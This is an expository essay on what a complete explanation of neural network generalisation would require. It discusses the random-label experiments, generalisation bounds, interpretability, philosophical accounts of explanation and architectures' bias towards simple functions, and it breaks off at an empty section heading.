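# From architecture to generalisation: what a complete explanation of a trained neural network would have to show

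## What has to be explained when a trained network generalises?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the function gives the right output on a set of examples, such as the right label for a photograph or the next word of a sentence. The trained function often also gives the right output for inputs that were not among the examples, which researchers call generalisation. Theory explains this only in part. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a theory of training is taking shape, but they concede that no unified framework yet explains why networks learn as well as they do.

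Generalisation is hard to explain because the parts of a network interact in complicated ways. This is true even though an experimenter can record every weight at every training step, and the equations that update the weights are known exactly because people wrote them.

### The parts

Simon and colleagues list four ingredients: an architecture, data, a task and a learning rule. The simplest architecture worth studying is the two-layer network, which Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes as

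$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x+b_j).$$

The input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, such as the brightness values of an image. Hidden unit $j$ multiplies each number by a weight from its own list $w_j$, adds up the results and a constant $b_j$, and passes the total through a fixed function $\sigma$. A common choice is the ReLU, $\sigma(t)=\max(t,0)$, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The output layer multiplies each unit's result by a weight $a_j$ and adds up the products. Without $\sigma$, the network would compute only a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, however many layers it had.

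A feature is a quantity that the network computes from the input and uses to produce the output. For example, a network with two inputs, $u$ and $v$, might have two hidden units, $\max(u-v,0)$ and $\max(v-u,0)$. The first feature measures how far $u$ exceeds $v$, the second measures how far $v$ exceeds $u$, and their sum is the distance between $u$ and $v$.

The data come in two portions. The training set holds $n$ pairs of an input $x_i$ and a correct answer $y_i$. The test set holds further pairs from the same source, which the experimenter keeps out of training; accuracy on it is the usual measure of generalisation. The task takes the form of a loss, a number that grows as the outputs get worse. With $\theta$ standing for all the weights together, a typical loss is

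$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i;\theta)-y_i\big)^2 .$$

Training starts from random initialisation: the computer draws each weight from a bell curve centred on zero, whose width the experimenter chooses. Gradient descent then repeats the update

$$\theta^{(t+1)}=\theta^{(t)}-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta^{(t)}),$$

where the gradient $\nabla L$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. In practice engineers use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time. Theorists often go the other way and let the steps become infinitely small, which turns the update into a differential equation, gradient flow:

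$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\nabla L(\theta).$$

The advantage of a differential equation is that one can sometimes solve it on paper. The solution describes how the weights, and the function they compute, change during training.

### One example, many fits

A model with two weights shows how much these definitions leave open. Let the model be $f=w_1u+w_2v$, and let the training set hold a single example with input $(1,2)$ and correct answer 5. The weights $(1,2)$, $(5,0)$ and $(-1,3)$ all fit it exactly, as does every other point on the line $w_1+2w_2=5$. On the new input $(1,0)$ these three fits give 1, 5 and −1, and the training data provide no basis for preferring one over another.

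Gradient flow leads to one particular solution, which depends on the starting weights. The loss is $\tfrac12(w_1+2w_2-5)^2$, and its gradient is always a multiple of $(1,2)$. Weights that start at zero therefore move only along that direction, following $(w_1,w_2)=(1-e^{-5t})\,(1,2)$. They converge to $(1,2)$, which gives a prediction of 1 for the new input. If the weights start at $(5,0)$ instead, the loss is already zero, so they don't move and the prediction is 5.

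Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner favour one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. Here it comes from the starting point and the learning rule together. Whether the prediction of 1 is correct depends on the rule behind the data, which the calculation does not determine. With the same training example and the same dynamics, the trained model generalises perfectly if that rule is $u+2v$ and fails if it is $5u$.

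The selection effect also holds for models with many more than two weights. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) considers any linear model with at least as many weights as examples. Each step of stochastic gradient descent adds some multiple of a training input to the weights, so a run that starts from zero ends at a combination of training inputs. Exactly one such combination fits all the data, and it is the fit with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). The paper's results count against small norm being the reason for generalisation. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the smallest-norm fit had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. After a standard preprocessing of the images, the norm rose to 390 and the error fell to 0.6%.

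### The random-label experiment

The textbook explanation of generalisation relies on limits to what a model can fit. A straight line cannot come close to all of a hundred randomly scattered points, so if a line does fit a hundred points closely, there is probably a real trend. Statistical learning theory makes this idea precise in a theorem. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) sets it out for philosophers. If a learner can return only functions from a limited class, one too inflexible to fit arbitrary data, then with enough examples its error on the training set is probably close to its error on new data, whatever the source of the data.

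Zhang and colleagues tested whether this explanation applies to neural networks. They first trained several networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, using the original labels. Then they gave every training image a label picked at random from the ten and trained the same architectures with the same settings. Each image kept its random label throughout, so a network could in principle memorise the pairings, but there was nothing else to learn. In these runs they switched off regularisation, the usual devices against overfitting, such as weight decay (a penalty that steadily shrinks the weights).

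| Network | Labels in training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, 1,649,402 weights | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet, 1,387,786 weights | true | 100% | 76.07% |
| Small AlexNet | random | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers, 1,735,178 weights | true | 100% | 52.39% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | random | 100% | 10.48% |

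On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10% accuracy, networks trained on random labels reached perfect or near-perfect training accuracy but did no better than guessing on the test set. Training took longer than with the true labels, but only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in a thousand classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels and 0.11% on the test set. Networks also fitted CIFAR-10 when Zhang and colleagues replaced the images with random noise. When they randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all the training data, and test error rose steadily towards chance level as the share of random labels increased.

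The small Inception network has a generalisation gap of about 14 percentage points with true labels and about 90 with random ones, even though the architecture, number of weights, optimiser and optimiser settings are identical. Any explanation based on those factors alone must give the same answer for both runs, and a bound loose enough to allow a gap of 90 points cannot explain a gap of 14. Zhang and colleagues apply this argument to several standard tools of learning theory, including VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, which both measure how well a class of functions can fit arbitrary labels.

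A second comparison in the table has drawn less attention. Inception and the fully connected network have nearly the same number of weights, and both fit the true labels perfectly, yet Inception classifies 86% of the test images correctly and the fully connected network only 52%. Inception uses convolutions, which apply the same small pattern detector at every position in the image. Something about the architecture has a large effect on test accuracy, but it can't be identified from the number of weights or the fit to the training set.

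Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network with only $2n+d$ weights can reproduce any labels on $n$ distinct inputs of dimension $d$. In their construction, every hidden unit computes the same weighted sum of the input, chosen so that no two training inputs give the same value. This places the inputs along a line. Each unit's threshold is just below one of these points, so the unit outputs zero for every lower point. The output weights can then be set in order from the lowest point up, because each one corrects its own point without changing those below. For CIFAR-10, with images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, this takes about 102,000 weights, a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception network. The resulting network is a lookup table, and there is no reason to expect it to label a new photograph correctly. Zhao makes the same point about the better-known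 universal approximation theorems, which show that a wide enough two-layer network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. These theorems establish that suitable weights exist, but not whether training finds them or whether the trained network generalises.

The classical explanation could be defended by arguing that gradient descent may reach only a small, well-behaved part of what the architecture can express, or that regularisation keeps the networks in check. But gradient descent itself fitted the random labels, so the part it reaches is not small in the sense that the theorem needs. Regularisation does improve test accuracy. Weight decay and random cropping of the images raised small Inception from 85.75% to 89.05%, and the difference on ImageNet was larger, with 59.80% without any regularisation and 77.84% with it. Still, 59.80% is far above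 the 0.1% expected from guessing, and the ImageNet network fitted over 90% of its random labels even with weight decay and dropout (another form of regularisation) switched on. The small AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit random labels, which gives the regularisation argument some support.

None of this refutes a theorem. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, a guarantee that holds for every possible source of data requires a limited class of functions. A network without that guarantee can still do well on data that suit it. The experiment thus moves the question from how much a network can fit to why the fit that training finds also works on new photographs when the labels are true.

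### No free lunch

Theory alone shows that an explanation of generalisation has to include the data. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates why with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds, and each kind is either tasty or not. Suppose a learner knows whether six of the kinds are tasty and must predict the other two. Four outcomes remain possible. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right in one outcome, one right in two, and neither right in the last, so its average error is one half. This is as true of a sophisticated algorithm as of a coin flip. The general theorem, due to David Wolpert, extends the result to all learners and all sets of unseen inputs, provided one averages over every possible target with equal weight.

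Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to this proviso because weighting all targets equally amounts to assuming that past examples are never a guide to new ones, and nobody has given a good reason to assume it. Even without that assumption, every learner that works from data alone fails on some target where another learner succeeds. This weaker result is enough to show that every such learner has an inductive bias, which helps only where it matches the target. Wolpert's *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses a learner's performance as an inner product of two vectors, both indexed by all possible targets, which roughly measures how well the learner's bias matches the targets that actually occur. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that real-world problems share a good deal of structure and that neural networks' biases fit it. If so, that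 fit also needs explaining.

### The chain of links

An end-to-end account of why a particular network generalises would run through four links:

architecture and initialisation → training dynamics → features → generalisation

The data matter at every step. The architecture and the random starting weights favour some functions before training begins, and whether that helps depends on the data, as the gap in test accuracy between the Inception network (85.75%) and the fully connected one (52.39%) suggests. The training dynamics depend on the data directly, because the gradient is a sum over training examples.

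How much a network's features depend on the data varies with the set-up. They may stay close to their random starting values (the lazy regime) or change to suit the task (the rich regime). Useful features alone do not explain generalisation. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks trained first on randomly labelled images and then on fresh ones. The networks learned something about the images in the first stage, which helped with the later task in some conditions and hurt in others. A complete explanation must also specify where the test inputs come from and what they share with the training set.

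Each link alone leaves a gap. An architecture's inductive biases do not determine which function training reaches, and equations for the weights may not show what the final weights compute. A description of the features does not explain why training produced them, and a test score measures how well the network generalises but does not explain why.

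## What must an explanation show to count as complete?

Researchers disagree about what would count as explaining a trained network. Some want equations that predict the course of training. Learning theorists want a guarantee about the error on new inputs, and interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of trained networks, want the algorithm that the weights carry out. An explanation can satisfy one of these groups without answering the others' questions.

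### Laws of training

Simon and colleagues call the theory they expect "learning mechanics" and list seven properties it should have. It should be fundamental, starting from a first-principles description of training. Theorists may temporarily assume something about the weights but must eventually derive it. The theory should be mathematical, and predictive in the sense that simple, repeatable measurements can check its claims. It should be comprehensive, covering the training process, the hidden representations and the final weights in a single account. It should also be intuitive, useful to engineers, and humble, meaning explicit about where it stops working.

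A comprehensive theory need not be exhaustive. Simon and colleagues point out that a map as detailed as the world would be as large as the world and of little use. They look for a theory that gives up detail for insight, which in practice means accurately predicting coarse summary statistics for the average case. They also expect a theory of realistic networks to break down in many small or handcrafted cases, which is slightly awkward because theorists have so far derived the most in those cases.

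### Guarantees

A generalisation bound is an upper limit on a network's error on new inputs. It holds with a stated probability, such as 95%, over the random draw of the training examples. A bound no better than the error rate of random guessing is called vacuous.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, set out five criteria for a bound that explains generalisation. The bound should be small, and it should vary with the network's width and depth as the generalisation error does. It should apply to the network that stochastic gradient descent produced, without compression or other changes. It should increase with the share of random labels, and it should fall with more training data as fast as the generalisation error does. No bound known at the time met all of the first four criteria.

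The fifth criterion comes from an experiment in which Nagarajan and Kolter trained fully connected networks on MNIST, one image at a time, until the networks classified 99% of the training images correctly by a wide margin. As the number of training images $m$ grew, the test error fell roughly as $m^{-0.43}$, but two well-known generalisation bounds rose at least as fast as $m^{0.68}$. Both bounds include the distance the weights move from their starting values, which grows with $m$. The bounds behaved better when the networks trained on larger batches.

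They also proved that uniform convergence, the standard proof technique, can't work in some settings. The technique bounds the gap between training error and test error for every function in a set at once. In their examples, the set contains only functions that gradient descent picks, all with a test error of at most $\epsilon$, yet the bound on the gap is still at least $1-\epsilon$. The result doesn't rule out that the technique could work for networks trained with weight decay.

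*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves a broader limit on formulas that estimate a network's true error from the training set and the trained function alone. The VC dimension $d$ of a class of functions is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. If the training set has at most $d/2$ examples, any formula of this kind is off by at least about 12.5 percentage points for at least 49% of the combinations of training algorithm and data source. The two-weight model $f=w_1u+w_2v$ shows why. Training it from zero gives the same weights whether the data follow the rule $u+2v$ or $5u$, so a formula that uses only the training example and the weights gives the same error estimate in both cases, even though the model fits the first rule perfectly and the second badly.

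Gastpar and colleagues conclude that a tight generalisation bound needs assumptions about the data or the algorithm. They also distinguish a bound from a test on held-back examples, which measures performance after training but gives little insight into its cause. A good bound, by contrast, is a theory of how learning algorithms behave under many conditions.

On that view, a guarantee must be valid and also match experimental results. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, set out seven requirements. The predicted error should follow the true error as the data, the number of examples, the architecture or the optimiser changes. It should also be close to the true error, efficient to compute and rigorous. They tested their own bound on 19 architectures and five image datasets. It followed changes in data, training set size and architecture, and was reasonably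 close to the true error, but it did not address differences between optimisers.

### The algorithm in the weights, and its history

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the field's product as explanations that are model-level (about the network itself), ontic (referring to things that really exist inside it), causal-mechanistic (tracing causes step by step from input to output) and falsifiable (making claims that an experiment could refute). Such an explanation has to explain how the network generalises. On their account, a network generalises to the extent that it has learned structure in the data, where structure means compressibility. For example, a short formula can generate a long table of a pendulum's positions over an hour.

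Several algorithms may fit the same behaviour. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of explanations in deep learning, and adds that researchers propose many of these explanations after the fact, without specifying and validating them in advance.

Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, thinks that studying only the finished network makes this worse. She calls this habit *Interpretability Creationism* in an essay of that title, which draws a comparison with biology. For centuries Europeans believed that a nesting bird was honoured to host a cuckoo's egg, and the story was hard to reject until biologists considered how such behaviour evolved. A pattern inside a network could mislead in a similar way. It might be vestigial, like the human tailbone, because the network relied on it early in training and no longer does, or it might be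 a side effect that never influenced the output. Language models at first behave much like tables of short word sequences and show grammatical patterns only later, so leftovers from the early stage could be mistaken for working parts. Experimenters can alter a pattern and watch the output, but Saphra warns that small changes to a few units may miss interactions between features, and may also put the network into conditions that did not occur in training, where odd behaviour means little.

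Her own example concerns text classifiers that her team trained repeatedly with different random seeds. The finished networks fell into clusters that generalised differently. The team suspected that each cluster was a separate basin, a region of the loss surface in which training gets trapped. They couldn't confirm this from the finished networks alone, because one cluster might contain slower runs that would later join the other. Using weights saved during training, they found that networks near the centre of a cluster became more strongly connected to the rest of it as training went on, as the basin explanation requires.

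Saphra acknowledges that static analysis is enough to show that a neuron responds to some property of the input, and that causal claims need interventions, which watching the training does not replace. She proposes repeating any analysis at several points in training. This seems a modest demand, but most interpretability research is still done on trained models, according to Quanta Magazine (2025). A theory of training would also have to derive a feature's history, which even a full series of snapshots only documents.

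### What philosophers ask of an explanation

In the classic philosophical account, given by Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim in 1948, to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and initial conditions, as an astronomer deduces an eclipse from the laws of motion and earlier positions of the sun, moon and earth. Neural networks look well suited to this account, because the update rule is an exact law and the experimenter sets the initial conditions. The best-known objection is that a valid deduction can infer a cause from its effect without explaining the cause. One can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Similarly, someone who deduces from high test accuracy that the weights must encode the true rule has not explained how the weights came about.

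Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver (2000) proposed mechanisms instead, which they defined as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from a starting condition to a finishing one. Philosophers developed this approach largely through case studies from twentieth-century biology, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*. A neural network involves two such mechanisms. Training turns random weights into trained weights, and the trained network turns an input into an output. An etiological account explains how a thing came to be, and a constitutive account explains how its parts produce its behaviour. Interpretability research mostly supplies the constitutive account, and Saphra wants the etiological one as well.

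Craver and David Kaplan argue that more detail improves an explanation only if it is relevant to the phenomenon, and they treat the phenomenon as a contrast, in which one thing happened rather than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* reports that Craver also accepts that an ideally complete explanation would often be unwieldy and that scientists have good practical reasons to leave things out. For networks, a question such as "Why does the small Inception network classify most new images correctly?" is vague until the contrast is stated. The number of weights is irrelevant if the contrast is with the same network trained on random labels, while the architecture matters and the labels are irrelevant if the contrast is with the fully connected network.

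James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) defines explanation in terms of intervention. Roughly, one factor explains another if changing the first, with everything else held fixed, would change the second. A good explanation therefore answers questions about what would have happened under other conditions. Valle-Pérez and Louis reach a similar standard from learning theory, since their bound has to follow the true error as the experimenter changes the set-up.

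### Six tests

The following list combines these authors' requirements, though none of them proposes all of it. It applies to an explanation that goes all the way from architecture to generalisation.

1. Stated start. The account specifies the architecture, the distribution of the starting weights, the data, the loss and the learning rule. It takes nothing from the outcome, which rules out final weights, observed features and test scores. If a theorist fits a constant to one run, only other runs count as evidence.
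2. Derived path. From that start, the theorist works out how the weights, or a few quantities that summarise them, change until training ends, without running the training. An assumption about the weights partway through is a gap until someone derives it.
3. Predicted features. The derivation yields the quantities that the trained network computes, precisely enough for a measurement to contradict it, before anyone inspects the network. Where researchers already know the features, the derivation must not use that knowledge, and the fair trial is a new network that nobody has opened.
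4. Predicted generalisation. The features and the source of the data together imply which unseen inputs the network gets right, which it gets wrong, and how many training examples it needs.
5. Predicted effect of changes. When an experimenter changes the architecture, the starting weights or the data, the same derivation gives the new result, including any failure, with no fresh assumptions.
6. Stated limits. The account lists its approximations and the range of networks, data and settings that it covers, with the size of the errors where possible.

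Most real accounts derive one step, assume the next and take a third from observation, so labelling each step is more informative than a single pass or fail. The list leaves out two of the properties that Simon and colleagues want, intuitiveness and usefulness, because an account can be complete and still be hard to follow or of no help to an engineer. Orgad, Barez, Saphra and colleagues put usefulness first in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, proposing to judge interpretability by whether it enables concrete decisions outside the field. That is a reasonable way to set research priorities, but it does not measure whether an explanation is complete.

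The two-weight model shows that the tests are not impossible to pass. Let the starting weights be $(a,b)$. Once gradient flow has fitted the single example (1, 2) → 5, the model's prediction for the new input (1, 0) is

$$1+\frac{4a-2b}{5}.$$

If the computer draws $a$ and $b$ from a bell curve of width $s$, the predictions scatter around 1 with a width of about $0.89s$, so the formula covers changes to the initialisation. A second training example whose input is not a multiple of (1, 2) determines both weights, so two such examples are enough to learn any rule of the form $w_1u+w_2v$, but no number of examples is enough to learn the rule $u$ times $v$. Ordinary gradient descent ends at the same point if the learning rate is below 0.4, and above that it diverges from almost every start. The third test is the one weak spot. The model passes it trivially because it has no hidden units and its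 features are just the inputs $u$ and $v$, whereas in a real network the features are a large part of what needs explaining.

### Four hard cases

Each of the following accounts has a quality that one might mistake for completeness.

| Test | Full log of training | Bound that ignores features | Decoded circuit | Prior chosen afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated start | yes | yes | no | no |
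| Derived path | no, recorded | no | no | no |
| Predicted features | no | no | no, observed | no |
| Predicted generalisation | no, measured | an upper limit only | yes, except for the data needed | no, measured |
| Predicted effect of changes | no | no | edits to the circuit only | no |
| Stated limits | yes | yes | varies | varies |

Saving every weight of the small Inception network after each of 100,000 updates would take about 660 gigabytes at four bytes a weight. The log would be a complete record of the weights but would explain very little. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) make the same point about trained networks in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* The weights and elementary operations describe a network completely, but nobody can say how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to them.

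The second test rules out running the training because anyone with the log and its training program could otherwise answer all of Woodward's questions exactly, by rerunning the program with another architecture or other data. Each rerun is a new experiment, and its result is known only when it finishes. A derivation should be a compact description that gives the result without the run, as the pendulum's formula gives the positions without the table. Lillicrap and Kording leave open whether trained networks always have such a description, and they think people currently understand the learning rules better than the results.

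The bound is a harder case, because it has an able defender. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, maintains that long-standing bounds already account for the generalisation that others find puzzling. One of them works as follows. Before seeing the data, the theorist gives every function $h$ in a countable set a probability $P(h)$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ satisfies

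$$\text{error on new data}\;\le\;\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

If the theorist assigns a probability of about $2^{-C}$ to a function whose description is $C$ bits long, the formula gives lower error limits for networks that compress well. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, no training errors and $\delta=0.05$, a network that compresses to 4,000 bits has an error of at most about 17%. The raw weights of the small Inception network, at 32 bits each, give a useless limit of about 1,900%. Random labels can't be compressed much below 3.3 bits each, so a network that has memorised them gets a limit above 100%. The formula can therefore distinguish true labels from random ones, which VC dimension cannot do. Wilson cites a published guarantee of 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of weights.

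This refutes the claim that no existing theory can distinguish the two kinds of labels, but it is only part of an explanation. Two networks with the same training error and the same compressed size get the same limit, even if one recognises ships by their shape and the other by the blue of the water. Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, prove a general version of this for most PAC-Bayes bounds, which apply to probability distributions over functions instead of single functions. The best guarantee such a bound can give depends only on how the training error is distributed among functions drawn from the prior, the distribution that the theorist fixes in advance. The bound also takes the compressible network as given. Wilson calls it "a fascinating open question" why larger networks should have a stronger bias towards compressible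 solutions. Simon and colleagues accept that a bias towards simple functions is probably part of the answer, and want to know how the architecture and the training process produce it.

A circuit is a group of weights and units that together carry out a recognisable computation. If a researcher decodes a circuit and shows that a network adds two numbers by a correct method, it follows that the network also adds pairs it never saw. In a few small cases, researchers have turned a decoded circuit into a short formal proof about accuracy. The researcher can also predict what happens if someone deletes a unit. But the method looks the same however many examples produced it, so the researcher can't tell from the circuit how much data the network needed. Nor can they predict what would have happened with half the training set or without weight decay, because the account begins with the trained weights.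 A decoded circuit may therefore completely explain how the network turns inputs into outputs, but an explanation of why the network generalises must also cover how training produced those weights.

The last case is a prior chosen after seeing the result. Suppose that a network has memorised random labels for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, and that a theorist then picks a prior which gives this one function a probability of 1. The training error and $\ln(1/P)$ are both zero, so the formula gives an error bound below 0.6% for a network whose real error is about 90%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which holds only for a prior fixed independently of the training data. Wilson stresses that one may use any prior to evaluate the bound, even one that the network's training never used, which is correct as long as the prior doesn't depend on the training examples.

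Many published bounds for deep networks use a valid variant in which the researcher trains a network on one part of the training data, centres the prior on that network and computes the bound on the rest. Picard-Weibel and colleagues observe that such a bound can be tight only if that network already generalises to the remaining data, so the method "witnesses generalisation rather than providing insight". They compared 14 published results with the guarantees from simply using the remaining data as a test set, and the test set gave the better guarantee in 13.

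To guarantee an error of 1.5% on 60,000 examples with one standard bound, at a 3.5% risk of being wrong, a prior that ignores the data must put a probability of more than $5.3\times10^{-12}$ on functions with a training error under 1.65%. On MNIST, a model that guesses every digit at random reaches such an error with a probability below $10^{-50000}$, far less than the bound requires. Picard-Weibel and colleagues note that one data-independent prior, which favours compressible networks, does yield tight bounds. They attribute this to compression rather than to the PAC-Bayes method.

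A theorist can also choose a prior after seeing the outcome without breaking any theorem. They might notice that trained networks tend to compute smooth functions, define "simple" as "smooth", and conclude that networks are biased towards simple functions. This account fails the first test even if every calculation in it is correct, because the definition came from the outcome. To pass, the theorist has to get the bias from the architecture and the starting weights alone, for instance by drawing random weights many times and recording which function the network computes with each draw before any training.

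## Is an architecture's preference for simple functions enough?

The prior over functions is the probability $P(f)$ that a network with random weights computes the function $f$. A group around the Oxford physicist Ard Louis thinks this prior explains most of generalisation. They argue that architectures favour simple functions before training begins and that the rules behind real data are also fairly simple, so gradient descent is mainly a fast way to find a function that fits.

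### Counting the functions that fit

A Boolean function of seven bits takes seven zeros and ones and returns a zero or a one. It has $2^7=128$ possible inputs, so a list of 128 outputs defines it, and there are $2^{128}$ such functions, about $3.4\times10^{38}$. Suppose a learner sees the correct output for 100 of the inputs. Since the other 28 outputs could each be zero or one, $2^{28}$ functions, about 268 million, fit the training data. Only 407 of them make at most two mistakes on the unseen inputs. A learner that picks one of the 268 million at random gets 14 of the 28 right on average, the same as tossing a coin for each output.

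A network that can express all $2^{128}$ functions does better only if it favours some of the functions that fit. Bayes' rule shows how the prior could supply this preference. If one draws random weights and keeps only the draws that fit a training set $S$, the probability of ending up with $f$ is

$$P(f\mid S)=\frac{P(f)}{P(S)}$$

for every function that fits and zero for the rest, where $P(S)$ is the total prior probability of the functions that fit. The data eliminate functions, but the relative odds of the survivors come from the prior.

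### How strong the preference is

The main quantitative claim about the prior is the simplicity bound,

$$P(f)\lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b},$$

in which $a$ and $b$ depend on the network but not on the function. $K(f)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the function's outputs. No algorithm can compute it in general, so researchers estimate it by compression. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, write the 128 outputs as a string in a fixed order and apply a Lempel-Ziv measure, which counts the new patterns that appear as one reads along the string. A string that repeats 01 scores low and a string of coin tosses scores high.

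*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) describes gaps in the bound. The bound has been rigorously proved only for the true $K(f)$, and only when $K(f)$ is large enough. It implies that a strongly biased network favours simple functions, but it doesn't explain why a network is biased. It also depends only weakly on the architecture, so it may miss differences between architectures that matter in practice.

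They derived the bias directly for one very small network. A perceptron without a threshold outputs 1 if $w_1x_1+\dots+w_nx_n$ is above zero, and 0 otherwise. Let $t$ be the number of binary inputs for which it outputs 1. If positive and negative weights are equally likely, every value of $t$ from 0 to $2^n-1$ has the same probability, $2^{-n}$. To see why with two bits, suppose the first weight is larger in size than the second. The input (0,0) always gives 0. If both weights are positive, the other three inputs give 1, so $t=3$. If only the first is positive, (1,0) and (1,1) give 1, so $t=2$. If only the second is positive, only (0,1) gives 1, so $t=1$. If neither is positive, $t=0$. The four combinations of signs are equally likely, and each gives a different $t$.

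With seven bits, $t=0$ therefore has a probability of 1/128, all of which goes to the one function that outputs zero for every input. A uniform choice among all Boolean functions would produce that function with a probability of $2^{-128}$. Seven functions have $t=1$ and share another 1/128. Far more have $t$ near 64, so each of those gets much less on average. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues also prove that, in the limit of infinite width, adding ReLU layers strengthens the bias towards lopsided outputs. The derivation doesn't use the outcome of training, as the first of the six tests requires, but a perceptron is much simpler than a useful network.

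### Weakening the preference on purpose

Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested whether the bias toward simple functions matters for generalisation by weakening it. They used fully connected tanh networks with ten layers of 40 units, in which the strength of the bias depends on $\sigma_w$, the spread of the initial weights. At large $\sigma_w$ the network becomes chaotic, and small changes to the input can produce unrelated outputs.

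In one experiment, networks were trained on 64 of the 128 inputs, from 1,000 random starts, and tested on the other 64. When the target function was simple, networks with $\sigma_w=1$ generalised much better than networks with $\sigma_w=8$. The advantage shrank as the target became more complex, and both did badly on very complex targets. A learner choosing uniformly among the $2^{64}$ functions that fit the training data stayed at chance level.

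The networks with $\sigma_w=8$ still strongly favoured simple functions. Their simplest functions were about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function. That wasn't enough, because the number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. If $P(f)$ falls as $2^{-K}$, the two factors cancel and random weights are about equally likely to give a function of any complexity. Mingard and colleagues measured something close to this at $\sigma_w=1$. If $P(f)$ falls more slowly, random weights are more likely to give a complex function than a simple one.

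They also used the prior to predict the result of training. A function that is wrong on a share $\epsilon$ of all inputs fits $m$ random training examples with a probability of about $(1-\epsilon)^m$. For example, a function that is wrong on a tenth of the inputs fits 64 examples only about once in 850 training sets. But if it is 20 bits simpler than the target and $P(f)$ falls as $2^{-K}$, its prior probability is about a million times higher than the target's, so averaged over training sets it is more than a thousand times as probable as the target. Networks with $\sigma_w=1$ typically settled on functions simpler than the target. The predicted distribution of complexities followed the main trends in the trained networks for three targets and several training set sizes.

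On 1,000 MNIST images and 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, a larger $\sigma_w$ again made generalisation worse. This evidence is only qualitative, because nobody can calculate the full prediction for functions of images. Changing $\sigma_w$ also changes both the prior and where gradient descent starts, so the experiment can't separate the two effects by itself.

### Does gradient descent sample from the prior?

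The prior can explain trained networks only if gradient descent finds functions in roughly the proportions $P(f\mid S)$. It does so exactly in the two-weight model $f=w_1u+w_2v$. If we draw both weights from a bell curve and keep only the draws that fit the example (1, 2) → 5, the predictions for (1, 0) have the same distribution as after gradient flow from starting weights drawn from that curve. The distributions match because gradient flow doesn't change the weights' component perpendicular to (1, 2).

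For real networks the evidence is experimental. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) compared two variants of stochastic gradient descent with Bayesian sampling on a Boolean target, and found similar probabilities for individual functions. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) made the comparison on a larger scale in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. For each set-up they trained between 10,000 and a million networks, each from new random weights, until it classified every training example correctly. They recorded the labels each network gave to the test inputs, treated each list of labels as a function, and counted how often each function came up. For the Bayesian probabilities they used a Gaussian process, which gives the prior exactly for infinitely wide networks.

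The two sets of probabilities agreed closely for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, on tasks that included handwritten digits and film reviews. Simple functions with few test errors accounted for most of the probability under both methods. The Bayesian probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and differences between optimisers were small by comparison. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the architecture is the main source of the bias and that stochastic gradient descent is a secondary one.

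There are two reasons for caution. The experiments with the usual classification loss included Bayesian probabilities only for functions that the optimiser had found, so they would miss any probable functions that training does not find. Also, a close correlation across hundreds of orders of magnitude is compatible with differences in test accuracy that an engineer would consider large.

### Random weights that happen to fit

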